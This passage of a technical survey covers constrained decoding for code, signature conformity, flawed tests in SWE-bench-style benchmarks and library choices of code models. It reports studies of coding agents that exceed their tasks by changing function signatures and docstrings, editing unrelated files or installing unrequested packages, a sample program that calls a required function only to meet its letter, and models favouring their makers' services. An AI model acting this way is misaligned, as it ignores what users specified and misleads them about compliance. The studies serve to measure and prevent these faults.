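Masking also has to enforce the layout that the next program requires. In another test, Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without masking, using a recommended prompt template and parser. Of 200 responses, 166 contained JSON that counted as a tool call, but the parser found none because the calls lacked the wrapper it required. Changing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while changing both recovered 196. A grammar written for the wrong wrapper would cause the same problem, however strictly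 the engine enforced it.

### Valid output from unlikely choices

A mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach it. Suppose a response can start with token *a* or token *b*, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without a mask, it would complete a valid response 10% of the time after *a* and 90% of the time after *b*. Both tokens can lead to a valid response, so the mask permits both, and the model still picks *a* 60% of the time.

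Now suppose we let the model write 100 responses freely and throw away the invalid ones. Of the 60 that start with *a*, 6 survive, and of the 40 that start with *b*, 36 survive. Only 6 of the 42 valid responses, or 14%, start with *a*. This is true conditioning, the model's own distribution restricted to valid responses:

$$
P(a \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14
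$$

Masking makes all 100 responses valid, but in 54 of them it blocks the model's choice of token somewhere after *a*. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches true conditioning at a given step only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid response. They also prove an upper limit on the distortion. This limit grows with the ratio between the highest and lowest chance, which is nine to one in this example.

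*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can affect code. The prompt asks for a function that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. `torch.matrix_rank` no longer works in that version, and its replacement is `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44% and the new one 19.21%. An engine that permits only existing functions should therefore lead the model to the new name.

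Instead, the model usually starts with `matrix`, which the engine permits because other valid names begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it. `power` is the most likely remaining token, and the probability of `matrix_power` rises from 0.20% to 57.70%. The resulting call is valid, but it multiplies a matrix by itself, which is the wrong computation.

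The simplest correction is to generate freely, check the result and try again if it fails. This gives exactly the conditioned distribution. In the example with *a* and *b*, this method would take about 2.4 attempts on average, since 42% of free responses are valid. If only one response in a thousand were valid, it would be far too slow.

Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, lets the decoder go back instead. When it finds that `matrix_rank` is invalid, it recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9%. Otherwise, it goes back and picks another token there, such as the `l` of `linalg`.

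Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. These functions still exist in version 2, but under longer names. The prompt didn't indicate the version, but the engine had a list of valid names. With version 2, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name 7.2% of the time without constraints, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. They had built this set to provoke the problem, but they also tested 1,000 completions taken from real GitHub files, where the scores were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. Masking helped in both tests despite the distortion, but much less than AdapTrack did.

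Park and colleagues proposed another correction, grammar-aligned decoding, in 2024. Its sampling method, ASAp, records the dead ends it meets and makes the paths that led to them less likely in later samples. Over many samples, this brings the output closer to the conditioned distribution, but the user has to repeat the sampling for every new request.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a valid completion in advance. Their method, SHIM, collects 1,000 free responses for a grammar and records whether each is valid. It then trains a small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction. In the example above, it would multiply 0.6 by roughly 0.1 and 0.4 by roughly 0.9.

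On 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with Mistral-7B as the language model, SHIM's output was on average four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than plain masking's. SHIM's simpler version took 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp's output was further from the conditioned distribution than plain masking's on most of the grammars, though Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples because it needed so much computation. They measured closeness to the model's own distribution over valid responses and did not measure whether the responses were correct. On four database queries the results were mixed, and plain masking came closest on one of them.

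### Checking types while the model writes

Most programs that fail to compile break rules that an ordinary grammar can't express. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks that values have the right type. Only 6% of the compilation errors in their models' code were syntax errors, and the other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

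In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num` and needs to continue. `parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number. A syntax check would allow `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B wrote, but the program would not compile. The type-constrained engine tracks the type of every variable so far and searches for operations that turn a number into a string. `.toString()` does this, so the engine permits the start of it and rejects the comma.

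This is much harder than checking a finished program, because the engine has to determine whether any continuation could make a half-written expression fit. Mündler and colleagues tested it on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. When models wrote new code or translated code from another language, compilation errors fell by more than half, but the share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. The gain was larger, 37% on average, when models repaired code that didn't compile.

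*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* tested the same engine on the same six models in 2026 and found the opposite. On HumanEval, at the lowest of three randomness settings, the constraint lowered the share of correct programs for every model, by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 82.3% to 72.3%, and even its compilation rate fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%.

The paper attributes the problem to an incomplete constrainer, an engine that rejects some valid programs. The paper's engine doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints, the engine would have rejected 982.

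One program counts palindromes by calling `isPalindrome`, which it defines further down. That is legal in TypeScript, but the engine accepts only functions that are already declared. It permits `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts that way, and then blocks the rest of `isPalindrome`. The model ends up calling `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, and then writes a helper function, `isN`, that the program never uses. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens.

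Runs that hit the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens explain only part of the loss. They made up 3.5% of constrained runs for Qwen-2.5-32B, and the engine also crashed on some programs. Training the model with rewards for programs that the engine accepts raised its constrained score to 77.6%, while its unconstrained score stayed at about 82%. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, the training closed the gap mostly by lowering the unconstrained score.

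Li and colleagues ran a third test of the engine, with four other models. They fixed several bugs and restarted generation whenever the engine spent more than 60 seconds on a token. When the model always took its most likely permitted token, the constraint lowered scores in five of eight comparisons. When it sampled at random and had three attempts, the constraint raised scores in all eight. Random sampling produces more errors for a type checker to prevent, which may explain the difference. Bugs, time limits and sampling settings seem to matter about as much as the type rules.

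*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* uses TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to isolate the effect of incompleteness. It starts with a complete grammar and removes one feature at a time. Each model generated 100 files ten times, and the table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | No constraint (%) | Complete grammar (%) | Comments banned (%) | Space before `=` banned (%) |
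|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Banning comments did no harm, but banning the optional space before an equals sign reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, the paper's widely quoted 97% drop. The grammar could still express every file's contents, since `name="x"` means the same as `name = "x"`, but the models almost always write the space, so the ban interfered on nearly every line.

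Of the failed runs, 86.5% exceeded the 60-second limit and 10.6% exceeded the 512-token limit. The engine tries tokens in order of probability until it finds a permitted one, so it may be slow when all the likely tokens are forbidden. A faster engine might have lost less. Qwen-2.5-32B lost almost nothing under the same ban, so 97% is the worst case the researchers found, not a typical one. A grammar should therefore permit the spacing and style that the model already uses, even when the requirement doesn't depend on them.

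### Restricting names to ones that exist

Some requirements can be checked against a list. A package name, for example, can be looked up in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Models often recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can exploit this by registering a name that models often invent and uploading malicious code under it.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles all 706,618 names in PyPI into an automaton that tracks which characters can come next in a valid name. The engine detects `pip install` inside a code block and masks invalid tokens only while the model is writing the package names that follow. Without it, five models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended on a test designed to provoke invented names. With it, none of the five invented any, but generation took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores didn't change, as one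 would expect when the mask is off during ordinary code.

The mask ensures only that a package name is listed in PyPI. Once an attacker has registered an invented name there, the mask permits it, so developers worried about this would need their own list of approved packages. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the packages suited the task, and a mask could turn an invented name into a real but irrelevant one, as with `matrix_power`. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with the mask on and 1,004 without it, an increase the paper doesn't explain. The current version doesn't cover other places where packages are listed, such as a `requirements.txt` file.

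A call to a web service has to combine an address, a method such as GET or POST, and parameters that may belong in several places. Many services publish the rules for their calls in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, automatically translate OpenAPI files into constraints for JavaScript code. Once the model has written the method, the constraints permit only addresses that accept it. After the address, they permit only the parameters defined for that address, and they prevent the model from closing the call until all the required ones are present.

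The main test had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and parameters for every model. When the model had to write the whole call, average correctness was 28% with constraints and 13% without, though the 13% excludes models that never produced code that ran. When the prompt supplied the method and address, the averages were 57% and 26%. Many legal calls were still wrong because the model had chosen a real address or parameter that didn't fit the task.

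Among models that could already write working calls, the share of code that ran fell with the constraints from 92% to 81% for whole calls and from 98% to 85% when the method and address were given. Maninger and colleagues suggest that distorted probabilities may be responsible. Their engine is also incomplete, because it accepts only one way of writing a call and rejects a valid alternative, `axios.request(...)`. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, though the researchers had not optimised the engine for speed. On 28 tasks from real GitHub projects, the average gains were smaller, and 6 of the 23 models did worse with the constraints when writing whole calls.

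Putting the service's documentation in the prompt reduced invented addresses and parameters but didn't eliminate them, and models then tended to add optional parameters that the task didn't need. Combining documentation with constraints produced the best individual scores, but more models did worse than they had with neither.

### Compiler messages during generation

Masks of this kind require access to the probability of every token. Users of a closed model get only the constraints its provider offers, usually JSON schemas and not the type rules of a programming language. Writing an engine for a full language is also a huge task. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Compilation* that the compiler part of Rust's codebase alone has more than 600,000 lines.

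A plain mask also can't change what the model has already written. In one example, a Rust function takes a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message, and then tries to use the reference, which Rust forbids. The error occurs at the dot in `tag.`, so a mask would block the dot and force the model to write some other name starting with `tag`. The proper fix is to make a copy two lines earlier.

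Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore send the unfinished program to the ordinary compiler. A small tool first closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, so that compiler errors reflect real mistakes rather than missing code. The model then receives the error message and can revise earlier lines. The team tested seven models on translating C programs to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the method produced fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than compiling only the complete file. It works with closed models and shows the model what went wrong, but unlike a mask, it doesn't guarantee that the final program is valid.

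## Fixed signatures and the tests that depend on them

Constrained decoding can force a model to write a required `def` line, but most users just state the signature in the prompt and rely on the model to keep it. Signature conformity means that other code can use the function in the way the specification promises. For this, other code must be able to import the function by name, Python must accept the specified calls, and the defaults and types must keep their meaning. Each variant below breaks one of these conditions for `count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]`:

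| What breaks | Variant | What the caller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `def word_count(path: str) -> dict[str, int]` | Importing `count_words` raises an error |
| Call | `def count_words(path: str, encoding: str) -> dict[str, int]` | `count_words("notes.txt")` raises an error, because the second argument is missing |
| Meaning of a default | `def count_words(path: str, lowercase: bool = True) -> dict[str, int]` | The call runs, but `The` and `the` now share one count |
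| Meaning of a type | `def count_words(path: str) -> list[tuple[str, int]]` | The call runs, but looking up `counts["the"]` raises an error |

Import errors are the easiest to notice and usually the most disruptive, because one missing name can stop a whole file of tests from running. Changes of meaning are harder to catch. Python doesn't check type annotations at runtime, so a function annotated to return a dictionary can return a list without causing an error until other code uses the result.

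Some variants fail only for certain callers. If the model writes `count_words(filename: str)`, the call `count_words("notes.txt")` works but `count_words(path="notes.txt")` fails, and tests that only pass the argument by position will miss this. If the function returns the `Counter` without converting it, the annotation is still correct because a `Counter` is a kind of dictionary, but looking up a word that isn't in the file gives 0 instead of raising an error. If the extra parameter is `lowercase: bool = False`, existing calls behave the same, so tests that call the function accept this variant, but a strict comparison of signatures rejects it because the signature isn't the one the prompt asked for.

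### How often coding agents change a signature

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the strict comparison in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of 7,427 tasks for coding agents built from 115 GitHub repositories. It tests for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as editing unrelated files or installing packages nobody asked for. For the code-generation tasks, the researchers removed the body of a function, left its signature and docstring in place, and asked the agent to complete it. In other tasks, the agent had to delete a file, move a function to another file, or run or test a function.

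To detect a changed signature, a program parses the agent's file into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structure a parser builds from source code. It then finds the target function in the tree and compares its signature with the original. The code only has to parse, not run. (Four of the other measures rely on an LLM judge, whose agreement with people "Checking code against the specification with a language model" covers.)

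The table gives the share of tasks in which the signature changed. Each agent completed 600 functions and moved 100.

| Agent | Model | Completing a function (%) | Moving a function (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 9 |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.0 | 1 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 4 |
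| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.2 | 2 |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 1 |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.0 | 1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0 |

These rates are low, and Do and colleagues conclude that agents mostly keep public interfaces intact. Agno's figures for completing functions are less reassuring, because between 32% and 59% of its files didn't parse, so their signatures couldn't be compared. The agents were also given the correct signature, so the test was whether they would leave it unchanged. They changed docstrings much more often. GPT-5 in OpenHands never changed a signature when completing a function, but it changed the docstring in 59% of those tasks.

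The paper's example of a changed signature comes from boto, a Python library for Amazon's cloud services. The function `fib` computes the next Fibonacci number from the current value, `cv`, and the last one, `lv`. GPT-5, running in Agno, had to fill in the body, but it also changed both defaults:

```python
# Original
def fib(cv=1, lv=0): ...

# GPT-5 with Agno
def fib(cv=None, lv=None): ...
```

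Both bodies add `cv` to `lv` and treat an `lv` of `None` as 0. When `cv` is `None`, the original sets it to 1 and continues to the addition, while GPT-5's version returns 1 immediately.

Both versions return 1 for `fib()`, 5 for `fib(5)` and 8 for `fib(5, 3)`, so a test suite with only such calls would pass. But `fib(lv=3)` returns 4 in the original and 1 in the new version. The new body would also have returned 4 if `cv` had kept its old default of 1.

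Telling agents to limit their edits did little to prevent signature changes. Do and colleagues gave two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of rules, one of which was to change only the part of a file that the task concerned. When completing functions with these rules, smolagents changed 16 signatures out of 600, up from 7 without them, and OpenHands changed 14, down from 20. Dedicated editing tools worked far better. One of them replaces only the body of a named function, so an agent that uses it can't change the signature. With these tools, smolagents changed no signatures and OpenHands changed one. OpenHands still had its ordinary file editor and probably used it to make that change.

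### Tests that demand names nobody specified

A mismatch between code and tests can also be the fault of the tests. An overspecified test, unlike one that is merely hidden, demands a detail that the written task never stated. According to *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". A test can fairly run `count_words` on a file the model has never seen, because the prompt specifies how to count. It would be unfair for the test to import a helper function called `split_text`, because the prompt doesn't require such a function.

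Overspecified tests are common in benchmarks built from real software projects. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a repository and a GitHub issue, and grades its code change with hidden tests. The developers who originally fixed the issue wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, and had no reason to make them accept every other possible fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen SWE-bench tasks for such faults, with three reviewing each task, and used the reviews to select 500 tasks for release as SWE-bench Verified.

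Many faults survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, each reviewed by at least six experienced software engineers. The engineers found material faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, enforcing particular implementation details and so rejecting working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking functions the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other problems.

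One of the narrow cases concerns pylint, a Python code checker. A user reported that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, ignored type hints, and asked to see "something like" `a : String` in the output. The original developers fixed this with a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the user's report. A model can make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail, because without a function of that name the import fails before any diagram is checked.

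In one example of wide tests, the original change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make a task hard to pass, so this sample will contain a higher proportion of them than the full benchmark. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, arguing that the audit shows how tests go wrong but that estimating how often they do would take a representative sample. The audit does establish a minimum, since the faulty tasks it found, about 82, are 16% of the full 500.

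Overspecified tests can also favour models that saw the original fix in training, since an equally capable model that didn't see it has to guess the unstated names. The tests for one task in the web framework Django need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, recalling in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would likely check the new behaviour. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

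### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and its task descriptions come with lists of requirements and interfaces a solution must provide. These lists should have prevented cases like `get_annotation`. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

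This audit began with all 731 tasks, so its rates describe the benchmark better than the earlier ones did. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these figures exclude any broken tasks it missed.

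Overspecified tests, which enforce unstated implementation details, are one of four main kinds of fault that OpenAI found in these tasks. The others are prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, misleading prompts, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution (see "Training on automated checks, and passing a check without meeting the request"). Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed some broken ones.

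*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, an attempt by Zheng and colleagues to repair the benchmark. They collected 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. In 75 of the 102, the tests were too narrow because they enforced exact strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task didn't specify.

### Finding overspecified tests automatically

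Reviews by five or six engineers per task are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu studied whether language models could find overspecified tests from the task description and the tests alone. They asked two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who know the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

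The judges answer on a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix passes the tests. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as one exact wording of an error message. A score of 4 means the tests depend on how somebody wrote the fix, for example on a new function name that isn't in the specification. The method flags a task only if both judges give it at least a 3.

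Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were ones that human reviewers had identified, including the 75 from SWE-Bench Pro Verified in their unrepaired form. The sound tasks were ones that all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had cleared and that nearly all leading agents had solved, with fixes that differed from one another. On 206 tasks not used to develop the prompt, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%).

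Detection was better on tasks from SWE-bench (97%) than on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (78%), where the longer specifications cover more of what the tests check. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% of the overspecified tasks but also flagged 18% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the two models together. All of these tasks are clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

Applied to whole benchmarks, the method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure is less certain because the sound tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the rate of false flags on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown. The judges also couldn't see the repositories, so they may have wrongly flagged tasks where an existing naming pattern in the code specifies a detail that looks open in the description.

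The flags do predict failure. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

Low scores don't prove that the failed solutions were right, so Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the requirements that the specification left open, then reran 2,186 failed solutions to 108 flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Because weaker tests always let more solutions pass, they also forced the model to loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. When they used the same prompt for both groups, withheld the judges' findings and allowed the model to refuse, it changed nothing in the 79 unflagged tasks, but its changes to the flagged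 tasks let 49% of the failed solutions pass.

In one flagged task, a user asked pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a common standard, under which such data belongs in `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the standard's cache folder instead. None of the 30 submissions passed that test, but all 30 passed the loosened version, including one that used `~/.local/share/`, the location named in the request.

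If every newly passing solution counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit because some of those solutions may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Their new pylint test, for instance, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the request gives no reason to use. The rerun isn't fully independent of the original flags, because the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

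### When the specification leaves out the names

In all these benchmarks, the tests came first and someone else's problem report served as the specification. The same mismatch appears when developers write a specification deliberately. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models, mainly Claude and OpenAI's o-series, to rewrite popular Python libraries with only the standard library. For each of 44 modules, the developer first wrote a contract covering its public functions, required behaviour and errors. A model then wrote the code, and a separate session wrote tests from the contract alone.

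All 44 finished modules passed their own correctness tests. Ding and Stevens also ran generated versions against human-written test suites that the models had not seen. For 33 of 40 modules, those suites failed at import because they used names that the contract had never specified. Ding and Stevens call this an omission in the specification, not a defect in behaviour.

Where the import worked, the results depended on how much else the contract specified. The module for YAML, a standardised data format, passed 67 of 67 tests, and one for reading configuration files passed 53 of 56. A Markdown module passed 80 of 110, because the contract left some of the syntax open. A module that retries failed operations passed 7 of 36, and one that locks files passed 0 of 13. Their contracts allowed different parameter names, types and ways of using the module, so the code followed its own contract but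 didn't work with tests written for another.

Ding and Stevens conclude that a more complete contract improved compatibility more than a stronger model did, but they give no figures for that comparison. The modules also differ in ways other than their contracts. The YAML module replaces PyYAML, a very widely used library whose function names a model may know from training whether or not the contract lists them. The import failures are stronger evidence, since no model can reliably guess a name that the specification leaves open.

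### Stating the graded interface, and what that gives away

To address this, some newer benchmarks state in the task every name and signature that the tests will use. Agents in *Zero2Repo* (2026) build whole repositories from scratch, and their instructions say that hidden tests will grade them and that they should implement a published interface contract. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) specifies an interface for each step of a long project, and its tests check behaviour only through that interface, which may be a command line, a set of functions or a file format. A few checks read the source code, but only to enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as which programming language to use. Expert reviewers compare each instruction with its tests.

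Listing interfaces in the task description fixes the names but not every detail that tests can depend on. SWE-Bench Pro's descriptions already list interfaces, yet the judges flagged over a third of its tasks, often because of an exact message or value.

Stating an interface can also give the solver part of the answer. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) rates how much of the reference solution a piece of information reveals. A score of 0 covers what something is called, where it is and how to call it, which the paper doesn't count as a leak. A score of 1 covers observable behaviour, and a score of 2 covers the mechanism, such as the algorithm or the helper functions that the code calls internally. A score of 3 means that a solver could practically copy the solution from the text.

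The line between 0 and 2 can be hard to draw, as the name `get_annotation` shows. It is part of the interface, because the tests import it, but it is also an internal helper of the original fix. A solver who learns its name and location learns that the fix looks up annotations in a separate function, and in which file. Wu and colleagues make a related point about SWE-Bench Pro, whose added requirements and interfaces reduce ambiguity but make the task different from solving the problem from the original report. Benchmark developers should therefore report who added the details and when.

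The pylint task could avoid the disclosure by testing through an existing entry point. A test could run pyreverse on the class in the report and look for the type in the diagram, without naming any helper. The test would have to allow some variation in the text, because the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`. This approach works whenever an existing entry point exposes the requested behaviour. If the task is to write a new function, as with `count_words`, no such entry point exists, so the prompt has to give the signature.

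On the same scale, the `Define` line in the `count_words` prompt scores 0 and the rule for counting words scores 1. "Use collections.Counter" scores 2 because it specifies what the code should call internally. That line is itself a requirement in this prompt, though in a benchmark of problem solving it would give away part of the solution.

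## Required and forbidden libraries, methods and algorithms

Mandatory API use is a requirement that the code employ a named library, function, method or algorithm. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and classes that a library offers to other programs.) "Use collections.Counter" in the `count_words` prompt is one example, and the ban on `open()` is the negative version. Demands about means come in four kinds, and each needs different evidence:

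| Demand | Example | What compliance takes |
|---|---|---|
| Use this library | "Use the `collections` module" | The result depends on something from the library; an import alone isn't enough |
| Call this function | "Use `collections.Counter`" | The code calls the function on the relevant data and uses what it returns |
| Follow this algorithm | "Sort the words with quicksort" | The code carries out the algorithm's steps, whatever its functions are called |
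| Avoid this construct | "Do not call `open()`" | No use anywhere the ban applies, even one that doesn't affect the result |

The following program shows why importing and calling aren't enough:

```python
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    words = Path(path).read_text().split()
    Counter(words)
    counts = {}
    for word in words:
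        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return counts
```

The program imports `Counter` and calls it on the right data, then discards the result and counts by hand. It would pass every test and a simple search for the call ("Checking code against the specification by program" covers better searches). The maintainer wanted `Counter` to replace the loop, so the program complies only on the most literal reading.

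A required algorithm is harder to check than a required library or method, because there may be no name to search for. A function called `quicksort` that returns `sorted(words)` gives the right order, but Python's built-in sort uses a different algorithm. The difficulty with bans is usually scope, since a ban on a package might cover everything in it or only the part its author had in mind.

Sometimes a hand-written substitute also fails the tests. *An approach for API synthesis using large language models* (2025) describes a Java task in which models wrote their own code to search JSON data instead of calling the library function `JSONPath.eval()`. Their code failed one test. According to the paper, a follow-up prompt that names the function can fix this.

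### What models use when nobody specifies

An implementation prior is the way a model tends to write a given kind of code when it has no instructions on how to write it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured these priors in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution. The prompt asked for an external library but let the model choose which one.

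The models' library choices were very similar. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it, though that doesn't necessarily make it a bad choice. They used pandas, a library for tables of data, in 58% of tasks, but never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. No model used more than 39 libraries across all the tasks.

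Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects poorly suited to Python, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model chose Rust. The researchers separately asked the models to rank languages for the same projects. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so a model's recommendation is a poor predictor of the language it will use.

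Some of a model's default preferences could benefit the company that made it. In May 2026, Catal, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* with 20 scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, for which several cloud providers sell comparable services. They compared ten models tied to Google, OpenAI/Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three control models with no known ties to these providers.

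The controls are necessary because a service may simply be popular. In a scenario about passing messages between programs, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. Google's models showed no special preference there, since the controls made the same choice. The study therefore defines bias as a difference:

$$
\text{bias} = \text{model's share for its maker's services} - \text{controls' share for the same services}
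$$

When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers, the largest being 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias was larger when models worked as agents and built ten-file projects. All seven affiliated models in that test favoured their makers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias.

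Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services had a 90.3% share in four later files that did unrelated jobs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a developer may prefer a single provider. The measure also doesn't show whether a first choice of another provider would have persisted as strongly. Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent.

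The prompts left the choice to these models, so none of them disobeyed an instruction. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows how much difference an instruction can make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol had to extend existing code in which all six endpoints (the addresses where a web service accepts requests) handled a certain detail one way, but the researchers wanted the new code to handle it the opposite way.

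Without guidance, the models did this in 0 of 60 trials. With a written rule, they did it in 59 of 60, and their code also passed the functional tests. With a code example but no rule, they did it in 38 of 60. One clear sentence in the prompt can therefore override a default that a model otherwise follows every time. However, the default in this experiment came from the surrounding code, and habits from training might be harder to override.

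### Rules that oppose a model's habits

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, April 2026) tested rules chosen to conflict with such habits. The study covers 11 models, 16 programming tasks and over 830 model calls, but its main compliance figures come from 247 complete runs on 12 of the tasks. In each run, one call produced a design, another wrote the code, and a third audited it.

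Each task had six constraints. Tang marked two in advance as counter-intuitive, meaning the model would probably do something else by default. One such constraint banned `asyncio.Queue`, Python's ready-made queue for concurrent programs, and another required parsing with text patterns instead of the standard `ast` module. The other four covered matters such as the language, output format and permitted dependencies. A script checked the code by matching text patterns and analysing its structure.

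The generated code failed 1 of 988 checks on conventional constraints (about 0.1%) and 46 of 494 checks on counter-intuitive ones (about 9%).

Styling rules account for 36 of the study's 47 failures. In two web-page tasks, the model had to use CSS Modules, which keep a component's styling in a separate file, but it usually wrote the styles inside the component. It broke one of these styling rules in 17 of 21 runs and the other in 19 of 21.

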